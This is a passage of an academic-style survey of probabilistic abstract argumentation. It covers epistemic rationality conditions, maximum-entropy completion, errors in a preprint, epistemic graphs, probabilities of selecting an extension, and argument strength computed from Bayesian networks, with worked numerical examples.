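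Rationality and coherence set upper limits on belief. Every coherent function is rational, but if A attacks B, probabilities of 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B are rational without being coherent. Neither condition depends on the direction of the attack. Coherence, for example, requires P(A) + P(B) ≤ 1 whichever argument is the attacker. The listener who thinks that homeopathic medicine is just water can therefore give the hay fever argument 0.9 and the unattacked reply 0.1 without violating either condition.

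The lower limits depend on the direction of attack. The founded condition requires full belief in the reply, because nothing attacks it, and so excludes this listener. Optimism requires belief in an argument when its attackers have little credibility. The argument's probability must be at least 1 minus the sum of its attackers' probabilities. If A's attackers have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, P(A) must be at least 0.7. An argument without attackers must have a probability of 1, so every optimistic function is also founded. The lower limit falls as attackers are added. Five attackers with a probability of 0.2 each bring it down to 0, although coherence still allows a probability of up to 0.8.

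When an argument has only one attacker, the upper and lower limits set by justifiability are equal, so the argument's probability must be 1 minus the attacker's. In the three-argument cycle, this gives P(B) = 1 − P(A), P(C) = 1 − P(B) and P(A) = 1 − P(C), and the only solution is 0.5 for all three. The agent who singled out A was therefore not justifiable, although it was coherent.

The involutary condition imposes the same equation on every attack, so all attackers of an argument must have the same probability. If A attacks B and C, and B attacks C, the only solution is again 0.5 for every argument, although the graph has no cycle. Hunter and Thimm consider this condition too restrictive. They favour the rationality condition, which leaves an audience much freedom but ensures that the arguments it believes do not attack one another.

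### Recovering Dung's semantics

We can turn a labelling into probabilities by replacing *in* with 1, *out* with 0 and *undecided* with 0.5. Thimm proved that every complete labelling then gives a justifiable function. In the chain C → B → A, optimism gives P(C) = 1 because C has no attackers. Coherence then gives P(B) = 0, and optimism gives P(A) ≥ 1 − P(B) = 1. The only justifiable probabilities for C, B and A are therefore 1, 0 and 1, which match the only complete labelling.

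In the mutual attack A ↔ B, coherence requires P(A) + P(B) ≤ 1 and optimism requires P(A) + P(B) ≥ 1, so the justifiable functions are those with P(A) = p and P(B) = 1 − p, for any p from 0 to 1. The three complete labellings correspond to p = 1, p = 0 and p = 0.5, and the other values of p have no counterpart in Dung's theory.

Thimm chooses among the justifiable functions by their entropy, which measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

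H(P) = −∑ P(E) log P(E) over all sets of arguments E, with 0 log 0 = 0.

Entropy is 0 when one set has all the probability and greatest when all sets are equally probable. Thimm proved that the justifiable function with the greatest entropy gives the grounded labelling.

Justifiability gives every unattacked argument a probability of 1 and every argument it attacks a probability of 0. Any argument whose attackers all have probability 0 must then have probability 1. Repeating these steps settles every argument that the grounded labelling puts *in* or *out*. Each remaining argument has at least one remaining attacker and no attacker with probability 1. Giving all the remaining arguments a probability of 0.5 satisfies both coherence and optimism. If there are k of them, there are 2ᵏ ways to accept or reject them. Entropy is greatest when all these ways are equally probable, which gives each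 remaining argument a probability of 0.5.

If a graph has stable labellings, they correspond to the justifiable functions with the least entropy. The lowest possible entropy is 0, which occurs when a single set of arguments has probability 1. Coherence makes that set conflict-free, and optimism requires every argument outside it to have an attacker inside it, so the set is a stable extension.

Thimm uses the centroid, the average of all the justifiable functions, as a compromise between these extremes. In the example with five drugs, it gives them probabilities between 0.14 and 0.64, so the doctor can at least rank them. These numbers come entirely from the attacks and reflect no evidence about the drugs themselves.

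Thimm also states, incorrectly, that the centroid always equals the average of the complete labellings. Suppose X and Y each attack themselves and both attack A. The only complete labelling leaves all three undecided, so the average for A is 0.5. But a justifiable function can give A any probability from 0 to 0.5, so the centroid gives A less than 0.5.

### Errors in the preprint

Proposition 3 of Hunter and Thimm's preprint is false. It equates the complete labellings with the three-valued functions that are coherent and founded, which would give a simpler route to Dung's semantics. In the chain C → B → A, probabilities of 1 for C, 0 for B and 0 for A satisfy all three conditions, but a complete labelling must put A *in* because A's only attacker is *out*. The proof uses coherence to guarantee that every rejected argument has an accepted attacker. Coherence doesn't guarantee this because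 it only sets upper limits on belief, so an agent can satisfy it by disbelieving every argument.

Optimism excludes this counterexample, but the proposition still fails with optimism as an added condition. In an example Thimm had already published in 2012, two arguments with probability 0.5 attack a third with probability 0. If the two attackers also attack each other, these values are justifiable, because the attackers' probabilities sum to 1, which makes the lower limit for their target 0. A complete labelling would leave the target undecided, since neither attacker is *in*.

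The difficulty is that optimism adds up the attackers' probabilities, so two half-believed attackers count as much as one certain attacker. A labelling does not add attackers up in this way. Polberg, Hunter and Thimm (2017), in *Belief in Attacks in Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation*, use two conditions that avoid the sum:

- Trusting: if all of A's attackers have probabilities below 0.5, then P(A) > 0.5.
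- Discharging: if P(A) < 0.5, then A has an attacker with a probability above 0.5.

When nobody doubts the attacks, the three-valued functions that are coherent, trusting and discharging are exactly the complete labellings. For functions that can take any value from 0 to 1, Polberg and colleagues keep the 0.5 threshold but replace coherence with two conditions. If an attacker has a probability above 0.5, its target must have one below 0.5, and if a target has a probability above 0.5, each of its attackers must have one below 0.5. The epistemic labelling is complete if and only if the function satisfies these two conditions and is trusting and discharging.

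The preprint also misstates Thimm's theorem about complete labellings by extending it to admissible ones. In the graph A → B, leaving both arguments undecided is admissible under the preprint's definition, but every justifiable function gives A a probability of 1. Neither error affects the theorem about greatest entropy.

### Filling in missing beliefs

Few people could give a probability for every argument in a large graph, so Hunter and Thimm consider partial assignments, in which a user supplies only some of the probabilities. The modeller chooses conditions, finds all the probability functions that satisfy them and match the user's values, and then reports either a range for each missing value or a single representative function.

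Suppose that A attacks B and the user supplies only P(B) = 0.3.

| Conditions | Possible values of P(A) | Greatest entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Coherent | 0 to 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Coherent and semi-founded | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Involutary | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Justifiable | none | none |

Choosing the function with the greatest entropy adds the least information to the user's values. Under coherence, this gives A a probability of 0.5, since no constraint requires a higher or lower value. In an example with two arguments, Hunter and Thimm complete P(B) = 0.3 with P(A) = 0.7, but they apply the involutary condition, which the user has not endorsed. In another of their examples, with three arguments, the user supplies only P(A) = 0.4. Coherence allows several pairs of probabilities for B and C, including 0.6 and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.3. The function with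 the greatest entropy gives both arguments 0.5.

The method needs a unique function of greatest entropy, which exists if the set of candidates is non-empty, closed and convex. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members. Coherence and justifiability define convex sets because they consist of linear inequalities, but the set of rational functions need not be convex. If A attacks B, the pairs (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8) for P(A) and P(B) are both rational, but their average, (0.7, 0.6), is not. The preprint wrongly includes the three-valued functions among the convex sets. The average of a function with P(A) = 0.5 and one with P(A) = 1 has P(A) = 0.75, which is not one of the three values. Convexity therefore cannot be used to guarantee a unique answer when only three values are allowed.

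Choosing the distribution with the greatest entropy also adds assumptions about how arguments are related. With P(B) = 0.3 and coherence, this distribution makes A and B independent and gives the set {A, B} a probability of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, even though A attacks B. Coherence allows this because it restricts only the probabilities of single arguments. Potyka (2018), in *A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation (Technical Report)*, warns that such strong independence assumptions may produce counterintuitive probabilities.

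Reporting a range of probabilities avoids the problem. Potyka shows that linear programming can efficiently find the lowest and highest possible probability of each argument when every condition is a linear inequality on the probabilities of single arguments. Ibs and Potyka (2020) apply such ranges to legal reasoning in *Explainable Automated Reasoning in Law using Probabilistic Epistemic Argumentation*.

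*Explainable and Computationally Efficient Decision Making with Quantitative Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Potyka, 2020) gives a medical example of how informative the ranges can be. Its eleven arguments concern two treatments for an injured limb, their effects and five studies. Before the user supplies any beliefs, every range runs from 0 to 1. If the user completely believes one study, they must also completely believe that immobilising the limb leads to atrophy and completely disbelieve in immobilisation as a treatment, but the range for physical therapy still runs from 0 to 1. If the user instead gives each of the five studies a probability of at least 0.5, all eleven arguments must have a probability of exactly 0.5.

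A range of 0 to 1 and the maximum-entropy value of 0.5 can both represent the same lack of information about an argument. The range shows that information is missing, whereas 0.5 could also be the answer of a user who has considered the argument and is undecided.

### Conflicting beliefs

The last row of the table has no solution. Nothing attacks A, so a justifiable function must give A a probability of 1 and B a probability of 0, which contradicts the user's 0.3. Users can also violate coherence directly, as in Hunter and Thimm's example of a user who assigns 0.7 and 0.6 to two arguments, one of which attacks the other. In both cases no function satisfies all the requirements, so there is no range to calculate and no function of greatest entropy to choose.

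The preprint suggests either keeping the user's values and choosing the function that comes closest to satisfying the conditions, or keeping the conditions and choosing the function closest to the user's values. It leaves the definition of "closest" to later work. Hunter and Thimm's 2017 journal article, *Probabilistic Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, develops a general framework for measuring how much an assessment conflicts with the graph. The framework builds on inconsistency measurement, a field of logic that grades how contradictory a set of statements is. The article also provides a method for reasoning despite the conflict.

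One simple measure of this kind is the smallest change that would remove the conflict. The values 0.7 and 0.6 must fall by a total of 0.3 to satisfy coherence, for example to 0.55 and 0.45. In the graph A → B, the value P(B) = 0.3 must also fall by 0.3 before a justifiable function exists. Potyka's satisfiability test also gives 0.3 in both cases, because it finds the smallest total amount by which the modeller would have to relax the requirements.

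The two conflicts are the same size but need different responses. A user who gives 0.7 and 0.6 to conflicting arguments may have judged each one without thinking about the other, and might revise the numbers if asked. A user who gives B a probability of 0.3 may have a good objection to A that is missing from the graph. In that case, lowering P(B) to 0 would discard the most useful information the user supplied.

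*Eliciting Rational Initial Weights in Gradual Argumentation* (2025) calculates similar ranges for numerical weights on arguments. It lists the epistemic approach among several that do not consider how to correct a system that violates their conditions. Hunter and Thimm's journal article comes close by describing how to reason despite a conflict, but it does not correct the values that caused the conflict.

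### Epistemic graphs

All the conditions above apply one rule to every attack in the graph, but people do not treat all attacks alike. *Epistemic Graphs for Representing and Reasoning with Positive and Negative Influences* (Hunter, Polberg and Thimm, 2018; journal version 2020) discusses an earlier experiment with two stories that have equivalent formal representations. In one, a newspaper reports that the more accurate of two weather services has cut its resources. In the other, a friend reports that a mechanic advising on a used car has made unnecessary repairs. Participants judged the two stories differently, apparently because of what they knew about the topics.

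An epistemic graph lets the modeller write separate constraints for separate arguments. It consists of a directed graph, labels for the arrows and a set of constraints on belief. An arrow can represent an attack, support or a dependency that is neither. In one example, a team needs exactly one of two specialists. Adding either specialist helps if the other is absent and hurts if the other is present, so neither specialist's arrow is simply an attack or support.

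The constraints are written in a formal language. Its basic expressions are probabilities of logical combinations of arguments, such as p(A ∧ B), the probability that A and B are both acceptable. The modeller can add and subtract these probabilities, compare the result with a number, and join the comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". One such constraint is p(A ∧ B) − p(C) − p(D) > 0. A distribution with p(A ∧ B) = 0.7 and p(C) = p(D) = 0.1 satisfies it, because 0.7 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.5.

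Hunter and colleagues illustrate the approach with two train passengers, Jack and Jill, who need different constraints for the same arguments. They are considering whether their train will arrive on time (A). They have heard that it usually runs late (B), and a travel app predicts that it will be on time (D). Jack has found the app unreliable, so his belief in A does not depend on D, even though he is certain that the app makes this prediction. Jill trusts the app and will believe A as long as she believes D more than B, so her constraint could be "if p(D) − p(B) > 0, then p(A) > 0.5".

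Constraints on combinations of arguments can also express conflicts that coherence misses. If A attacks B, the constraint p(A ∧ B) = 0 means that the agent never accepts both. Suppose again that P(B) = 0.3. The range for P(A) is still 0 to 0.7, but the maximum-entropy value falls from 0.5 under coherence to 0.35, because {B} must have a probability of 0.3 and {A} and ∅ share the remaining 0.7 equally. The maximum-entropy value therefore depends on whether the modeller treats the attack as a limit on two separate beliefs or as a ban on accepting both arguments, and the graph does not determine which to use.

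Epistemic graphs can leave a relation unspecified when the modeller knows too little about it, and they need not include the founded condition. Hunter and colleagues note that a patient may withhold an embarrassing fact from a doctor, so the patient may have in mind a strong objection to an argument that looks unattacked to the doctor. For survey data, they define a version of the language restricted to a fixed set of values, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, to match the answers on an agreement scale.

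This freedom makes the constraints more important than the arrows. A modeller can write constraints that link arguments with no arrow between them, or that allow an agent to fully believe both an argument and its attacker. The graph alone then implies little about anyone's beliefs, and the modeller must find evidence for each constraint. Hunter and colleagues give no method for obtaining the constraints, but they expect that machine learning could generate them from crowdsourced data.

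### Belief in attacks

A person can accept two arguments and still doubt that one attacks the other. Polberg and colleagues give the example of a woman listening to a political discussion on the radio. One speaker argues for higher taxes on the rich because the economy is doing badly and the rich pay too little (A₁). Another replies that, according to government statistics, the rich are increasingly moving abroad (A₂). The listener may believe the statistics but not see why they count against the tax, because the second speaker didn't state the connection. She may infer a different connection or none at all.

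Polberg and colleagues use two probability functions, one over sets of arguments and one over sets of attacks. The probability of an attack is the listener's degree of belief that the attacker really attacks its target. The attack remains in the graph whatever its probability, unlike an uncertain attack in the constellations approach.

They then rewrite the earlier conditions so that an attack counts only if its probability is high enough. The new version of coherence requires P(A) + P(B) ≤ 1 only if the probability that A attacks B is above 0.5. The listener can therefore give both A₁ and A₂ a probability of 0.8 if she gives the attack between them a probability of 0.2.

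The threshold makes the limit on A₁ change abruptly. If she gives A₂ a probability of 0.8 and the attack 0.51, A₁ can have a probability of at most 0.2. If she gives the attack 0.49, it places no limit on A₁. Raising her belief in the attack by 0.02 can therefore require her to lower her belief in A₁ by 0.6 or more, even though the approach was meant to represent degrees of belief.

Polberg and colleagues also ask how belief in an attack relates to belief in the attacker. One family of conditions keeps the two beliefs separate. If one witness reports that a robber fled by car and another that he fled by bicycle, we can be certain that the reports conflict without believing either witness. A second family links the two beliefs, and its strictest condition gives each attack the same probability as its attacker. This condition can suit graphs built from a logical knowledge base, but it excludes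 the probabilities of the radio listener, who gives A₂ 0.8 and its attack only 0.2.

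## Probability that an argument belongs to the chosen outcome

Thimm and colleagues use probability to predict which of several defensible positions people will choose when they have to settle on one. The graph is certain, and a semantics determines its extensions, each a set of arguments that can reasonably be accepted together. P(E) is the probability that an agent or a community will select the extension E. The semantics does not rank the extensions, and the probabilities add outside information about whoever will choose.

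For the patient who dreads scars, a doctor might give a probability of 0.8 to the extension with the drug and 0.2 to the one with surgery. The doctor is predicting what the patient will do, and the patient's attitude need not be rational. The approach also covers groups. For example, when several politicians defend different programmes, each acceptable as a position in the debate, an opinion poll can be used to give each programme's extension a probability. If every politician argues for tax cuts on the ground that they promote growth, this argument has a probability of 1 of being in the winning programme, however the votes divide.

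The probability here is that the patient selects an extension containing A. This is an ordinary event, and the doctor can check later whether it happened, so Prakken's point that an argument is in general neither a statement nor an event causes no difficulty.

### From extensions to arguments

A probability function P is based on a given set of extensions if P(E) = 0 for every E outside that set. The sum that gives the probability of a single argument then runs only over extensions:

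P(A) = ∑ P(E) over the extensions E with A ∈ E.

The probability that the outcome contains several arguments together is the sum over the extensions that contain them all.

Thimm and colleagues illustrate this with a graph of five arguments, here called A, B, C, D and F. A and B attack each other, B attacks C, C attacks both D and F, and D and F attack each other. The preferred extensions, which are also the stable ones, are {A, C}, {B, D} and {B, F}. The table gives three of the functions based on these extensions.

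| Function | {A, C} | {B, D} | {B, F} | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | P(D) | P(F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Uniform | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The uniform function has the greatest entropy, so it is the natural choice for someone who knows nothing about the chooser. It reduces the probability of an argument to a count:

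P(A) = (number of extensions containing A) / (number of extensions).

B gets 2/3 because it belongs to two of the three extensions. Thimm's epistemic version of maximum entropy gives all five arguments 0.5, because it spreads probability over many more sets than these three. The count also depends on the semantics. The graph has five complete extensions (∅, {B} and the three preferred ones), and a uniform function on those gives B a probability of 3/5 and every other argument 1/5. Thimm and colleagues consider the information in such a count rather weak. B is more probable than A only because choosing B leaves a further choice between D and F.

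Under grounded semantics there is nothing to predict, since the only extension has probability 1. If a graph has no stable extension, no probability function can be based on its stable extensions, because there is no set to assign probability to.

### Lower and upper envelopes

Suppose the three rows of the table come from three forecasters and we have no reason to trust one more than another. We can keep all three functions and report, for each argument, the lowest and highest probability that any of them gives it. These are the lower and upper envelopes:

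lower P(A) = inf P(A) and upper P(A) = sup P(A), over all the functions P in the set.

The probability of B then ranges from 0.5 to 0.7, that of A from 0.3 to 0.5, and that of F from 0 to 0.6. The upper probability of an event is always 1 minus the lower probability that it does not happen. However, lower probabilities do not simply add. The lower probabilities of {B, D} and {B, F} are 0.1 and 0, yet the lower probability of B is 0.5, because no single forecaster gives a low probability to both extensions. Such envelopes belong to the theory of imprecise probabilities, which generalises de Finetti's account of probabilities as betting prices.

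If we admit every function based on the preferred extensions, the ranges only restate whether an argument is sceptically or credulously accepted. One such function gives {A, C} a probability of 1, so the lower probability of B is 0. Another gives {B, D} a probability of 1, so the upper probability of B is 1. Thimm and colleagues prove that, in general, the lower probability of an argument is 1 if it is sceptically accepted, meaning it belongs to every extension, and 0 otherwise. Its upper probability is 1 if it is credulously accepted, meaning it belongs to at least one extension, and 0 otherwise. For complete semantics, the arguments with a lower probability of 1 are exactly those in the grounded extension.

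So the attacks don't determine how likely each choice is, and any probability strictly between 0 and 1 has to come from knowledge of the chooser. Partial knowledge can be enough to narrow the range. If the doctor knows only that the patient is at least three times as likely to choose the drug as surgery, the probability of surgery lies between 0 and 0.25. Thimm and colleagues leave such restricted sets of probability functions to future work, and suggest estimating the probabilities from the past choices of the same agent or community in similar decisions. That seems feasible for an electorate but is harder for a patient who will face this decision once.

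Even a well-estimated distribution does not show how much the possible outcomes differ. *Diversity of Extensions in Abstract Argumentation* (2026) warns that looking at one arbitrarily chosen extension can hide trade-offs, and bases its measure of diversity on the symmetric difference, the set of arguments that belong to exactly one of two extensions. {B, D} and {B, F} differ in two arguments, and with an even chance between them, B is still certain to be chosen. {A, C} and {B, D} differ in four, and with an even chance between them, only the rejection of F is certain.

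### Conditions that now hold automatically

In the epistemic approach, a modeller decides whether an agent's beliefs must satisfy conditions such as coherence. Here, some of these conditions follow from the choice of semantics.

The probability function is coherent as long as every extension is conflict-free. If A attacks B, no conflict-free set contains both, so selecting an extension with A and selecting one with B are mutually exclusive, and their probabilities sum to at most 1. The function is therefore also rational. Conflict-freeness guarantees more than coherence, because the probability of selecting an extension with both A and B is always 0. All the arguments can therefore have probability 1 only if the graph has no attacks.

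Foundation, the condition that every unattacked argument has probability 1, is guaranteed if only complete extensions can have positive probability. A complete extension contains every argument it defends, and any set trivially defends an argument that has no attackers, so an unattacked argument belongs to every complete extension. So does every other member of the grounded extension. Admissibility is not enough, because in the chain C → B → A the empty set is admissible, and assigning it all the probability gives the unattacked argument C probability 0.

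Optimism requires stable extensions. A stable extension attacks every argument outside it, so if the selected extension leaves out A, it must contain an attacker of A. The probability of leaving out A, 1 − P(A), is therefore at most the probability of selecting at least one attacker, which is at most the sum of the attackers' probabilities. Rearranging gives P(A) ≥ 1 − ∑ P(B) over the attackers B of A. For example, the attackers of D are C and F, so in the first row of the table the lower limit for D is 1 − 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.1, which equals P(D).

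Preferred extensions do not guarantee optimism. In the three-argument cycle, the only preferred extension is empty, so all three arguments have probability 0. Optimism would require a probability of 1 for each, since its only attacker has probability 0. Riveret and colleagues point out that optimism can fail whenever none of an argument's attackers is *in*, because an attacker that is not *in* may be *undecided* rather than *out*. They consider the status of optimism open to discussion. The probability of 0 is compatible with the value of 0.5 that justifiability gives these arguments in the epistemic approach, since 0.5 there expresses indecision and 0 here is the chance that the argument belongs to the outcome.

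This approach cannot distinguish between arguments when the only complete extension is empty. *Extension-ranking Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (2025) gives an example from a criminal case with three arguments: the suspect is guilty, the suspect has an alibi, and someone saw the suspect at the crime scene. The alibi attacks guilt, and the sighting attacks both the alibi and itself. The only complete extension is empty, so every function based on complete extensions gives all three arguments a probability of 0. The paper instead orders sets of arguments by how plausible it is to accept them, without using probabilities, so it can also compare sets that are not extensions.

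### Absent arguments and the label "off"

The patient's doctor knows which arguments are in the graph, but an observer is often unsure both of the graph and of the choice people will make once it is settled. Riveret and colleagues represent both kinds of uncertainty with one distribution by adding a fourth label, *off*, for an argument that is absent. To form a labelling, they first select a subgraph in which every argument appears with all its subarguments, and label every argument outside it *off*. They then label the remaining arguments *in*, *out* or *undecided* according to the chosen semantics. A probabilistic labelling frame consists of the full graph, a rule specifying which labellings are allowed, and a probability distribution over those labellings.

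In the example, which uses preferred semantics, arguments B and C attack each other. Both are present with probability 0.8, and B is present alone with probability 0.2. When both are present, they have two preferred labellings, and the example divides the 0.8 equally between these labellings.

| Arguments present | B | C | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | *in* | *out* | 0.4 |
| B and C | *out* | *in* | 0.4 |
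| B only | *in* | *off* | 0.2 |
| C only | *off* | *in* | 0 |
| neither | *off* | *off* | 0 |

B is *in* with probability 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and C is *in* with probability 0.4. The remaining 0.6 for C is a 0.4 chance that C is present and loses plus a 0.2 chance that nobody puts it forward. Adding up the rows for each subgraph gives the constellations probabilities again, 0.8 and 0.2.

The reverse calculation is impossible, because the probabilities of the subgraphs do not determine how to divide the 0.8. If the chooser always prefers C when it is available, B is *in* with probability 0.2 and C with probability 0.8. If the chooser always prefers B, the probabilities are 1 and 0. So B's probability can be anywhere from 0.2 to 1, and C's anywhere from 0 to 0.8. The constellations approach gives the lower ends of these ranges under sceptical acceptance and the upper ends under credulous acceptance.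 Choosing a number inside a range requires information about the selection, which the constellations approach does not represent.

Riveret and colleagues also return to the scientist whose program runs on a distant machine. Under grounded semantics, D (the program is not running) was accepted with probability 0.1, and otherwise both C (it is running) and D were undecided. Suppose the scientist adopts preferred semantics instead and judges from experience that C is twice as credible as D whenever either could be accepted. C is then *in* with probability 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, and D with probability 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.4. (The published figures are 0.61 and 0.39 because they add rounded terms.) The scientist has found no new argument, but the change of semantics and the two-to-one ratio have replaced a 0.9 chance of indecision with a definite verdict in every case.

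The framework leaves the meaning of such a ratio open. Riveret and colleagues allow it to express how credible an agent finds each labelling or how likely a community is to approve it. These differ greatly for the scientist, because nobody can choose whether the program is running.

### Is being chosen a reason to accept?

A person can be likely to select an argument for reasons unrelated to its merits, as with the patient who fears scars. The selection objection is that an argument's chance of being chosen may therefore be no reason to accept it. The strength of this objection depends on whether the argument concerns what to do or what to believe.

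Riveret and colleagues recall the puzzle of Buridan's donkey, which starves because it cannot decide between two equally good options. An agent who has to act must pick one option, and it then no longer matters that another was credulously acceptable. An agent forming beliefs can take an overall view of the alternatives without picking one.

Prakken, in *Combining sceptical epistemic reasoning with credulous practical reasoning*, defends this asymmetry with the example of John, a lecturer who has promised to give a talk in a remote town on the day he wants to finish a paper. He can travel by car or by bus, but he cannot work in either. If he has no reason to prefer the talk to the paper, he may simply choose one. Then his friend Bob mentions a train, on which he could work, and another friend, Mary, warns of a railway strike. Bob does not believe there will be a strike, and John trusts them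 equally. Prakken argues that it would not be rational for John to choose to believe that the train will run and act on that belief. Whether there will be a strike is a question of fact, so he should investigate further, for example by phoning the railway company. A conflict between actions has no corresponding truth to find, so it is rational to choose arbitrarily between acceptable actions.

*Some Considerations on Epistemic and Practical Reasoning in Abstract Argumentation* (Baroni and Giacomin, 2018) turns a version of this case into a graph with the same shape as the five-argument example above. A is the argument that there will be no strike, B is the argument that there will be one, and C, D and F are the arguments for taking the train, the car and the bus. C attacks D and F but is not attacked by them, because John can work on the train. The preferred extensions are therefore {A, C}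 (no strike, train), {B, D} (strike, car) and {B, F} (strike, bus).

The uniform function now gives the strike a probability of 2/3, because John has two ways to travel if there is a strike and only one if there isn't. If he could also take a taxi, on the same terms as the car and the bus, the probability of a strike would rise to 3/4. The figure of 2/3 is the correct probability that an agent drawing one of the extensions at random would choose one that contains the strike, but it makes no sense as an estimate of whether the trains will run, since nothing about Mary or the railway supports it.

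Prakken's system avoids this problem by treating the two kinds of argument differently. It evaluates the beliefs with grounded semantics, which leaves the strike undecided. It then discards the train, because the train may not be available, and applies preferred semantics to what remains, which gives {car} and {bus}. Giving each a probability of 0.5 is now a sensible way to describe an arbitrary choice. Baroni and Giacomin also describe a more cautious method, which leaves the train undecided, and therefore the car and the bus too. They think this fits the attacks better, since dropping the train would ignore an option John prefers to both others. Under this method, he has no set of actions to choose from until he learns more about the strike.

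Prakken accepts that John may be right to weigh his options by the probability of a strike, rather than wait for certainty, when he can quantify all the uncertainty and everything he values. But for this calculation John needs the probability that the trains will stop, which depends on how reliable Mary and Bob are. He can't use the probability that he will adopt an extension containing the strike in its place.

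For an observer, a selection probability can express a belief about what someone will choose. Prakken considers the inference that John will finish his paper because he has decided to finish it and tends to achieve his goals. The premise that John has decided to finish it is the observer's belief about a fact, that John has adopted a goal. The doctor's 0.8 is likewise a belief about a fact, that the patient will choose the drug. It is a good reason to stock the drug, but the patient would be reasoning in a circle if they chose the drug because they were likely to choose it.

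Other people's likely choices can still matter to someone who has to act. If two friends have lost each other in a town and one will probably go to the station, the other has a reason to go there too. On a question of fact, however, a forecast that people will accept an argument supports that argument only if we have separate grounds for thinking their choices tend to be correct. In the election example, the argument about tax cuts is certain to be in the next programme, but this does not show whether tax cuts promote growth.

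For questions of fact, a defender of the approach could abandon selection and let P(E) be the degree of belief that E is the correct outcome. The scientist's ratio makes sense on this reading. The probability is then an ordinary degree of belief, with the added assumption that the correct outcome is one of the extensions. If the extensions are complete, that assumption rules out the degrees of belief of the listener who thinks homeopathic medicine is just water, as the founded condition does.

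## Probability computed from premises, inferences and conclusion

Prakken objects to P(A) because an argument is in general neither a statement nor an event. This objection is hardest to answer when probabilities are degrees of belief. Prakken's *On Relating Abstract and Structured Probabilistic Argumentation* gives the example of an argument that Mathieu presumably speaks French, because he is Belgian and the large majority of Belgians speak French. Both premises and the conclusion are statements, so each has a probability. But the argument also contains an inference, which can be reliable or unreliable but not true or false. Someone who is certain of the premises and 80% confident of the conclusion could report either 1 or 0.8 as the probability of the argument. If a graph shows only a node called A, we cannot tell which one they mean.

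Prakken distinguishes intrinsic uncertainty in an argument, which concerns the truth of its premises or the reliability of its inferences, from extrinsic uncertainty about the argument, which concerns whether some agent accepts that it exists. When Olga says only that the car is very fast, Paul may think she probably meant that fast cars are unsafe, even though he thinks the cost of insurance would have been a better objection. A valid proof from premises that are certain has the greatest possible intrinsic strength, but it can have a low extrinsic probability if few people in the debate know it.

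### Three definitions of strength

Hunter (2013) defines the strength of an argument in classical logic as the probability that all its premises are true together. For example, an argument might have the premises a and "if a then b" and the conclusion b. Its premises are both true exactly when a and b are both true, so its strength is P(a ∧ b). If this is 0.6 and the probability that b is true without a is 0.3, the conclusion has a probability of 0.9, which is higher than the argument's strength. Strength in this sense is a lower limit on the probability of the conclusion, which may be true for reasons the argument does not mention.

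The definition suits classical logic because true premises guarantee the conclusion there. When inferences are fallible, it gives a strength of 1 to every argument from certain premises, however weak the inference, so the argument about Mathieu would be as strong as a mathematical proof.

A modeller could try to move the doubt from the inference into a premise, such as "If Mathieu is Belgian, he speaks French". Prakken and de Winter, in *Abstraction in Argumentation*, test this idea on one of Hunter's examples. Hunter gives a probability of 0.9 to the argument that a patient has a cold, judging by the symptoms, and 0.1 to the argument that influenza is a possible diagnosis because it is currently very common. In Hunter's graph, the influenza argument attacks the cold argument, which does not attack back. The example is meant to show that a weaker argument can sensibly attack a stronger one.

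Prakken and de Winter find no contents for the two arguments that fit both the graph and the numbers. If the influenza argument only blocks the inference from the symptoms to a cold, the attack goes in only one direction, but the premises are all certain and both probabilities should be 1. Turning the generalisations into "if … then" premises of classical logic changes what the numbers mean, because such a premise is true whenever its first part is false. If one patient in ten has the symptoms and none of those patients has a cold, "if the patient has these symptoms, the patient has a cold" is still true of 90% of patients. The premises could instead state that 90% of patients with these symptoms have a cold, but that when influenza is common, 10% of them have influenza. Then 90% of them do not have influenza, which yields a third argument that defeats the influenza argument, so the graph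 is no longer the one Hunter gave.

Two other definitions take the reliability of the inferences into account.

- Timmer, Meyer and colleagues (2016), in *A Two-phase Method for Extracting Explanatory Arguments from Bayesian Networks*, use the probability of the conclusion given all the evidence, or the equivalent odds, as one measure of strength.
- Prakken uses the probability that all the argument's premises and conclusions, including the intermediate conclusions, are true together. For deductive arguments this equals Hunter's strength.

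### A motive and a DNA match

Timmer and colleagues extract arguments from Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a directed graph of variables with a probability table for each variable, given the variables that point to it. Together the tables determine a joint distribution. One of their examples concerns a criminal suspect:

- The suspect had a motive with probability 0.05.
- The suspect committed the crime with probability 0.5 given a motive and 0.01 without one.
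- A psychological report finds a motive with probability 0.6 if there is one and 0.1 if there is not.
- The suspect has an identical twin with probability 0.01.
- The suspect's DNA is certain to match the sample from the crime scene if the suspect is guilty or has a twin. Otherwise it matches with a probability of one in a million.

The report finds a motive and the DNA matches. An innocent suspect's DNA matches with a probability of about 0.01, almost entirely because of the possible twin. We can therefore calculate:

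P(motive | report) = (0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.24

P(crime | report) = 0.24 × 0.5 + 0.76 × 0.01 = 0.1276

P(crime | report and match) = 0.1276 / (0.1276 + 0.8724 × 0.01) ≈ 0.936

P(motive | report and match) = 0.24 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01) / 0.1363 ≈ 0.889

Prakken gives these strengths as 95% for the crime and 89% for the motive, but the tables give 93.6% for the crime. The table below compares the three definitions, all calculated after the evidence is known.

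| Argument | Premises true | Conclusion true | All statements true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report, so motive | 1 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| Report, so motive; motive and match, so crime | 1 | 0.936 | 0.880 |
| Report, so no motive; no motive and match, so crime | 1 | 0.936 | 0.056 |

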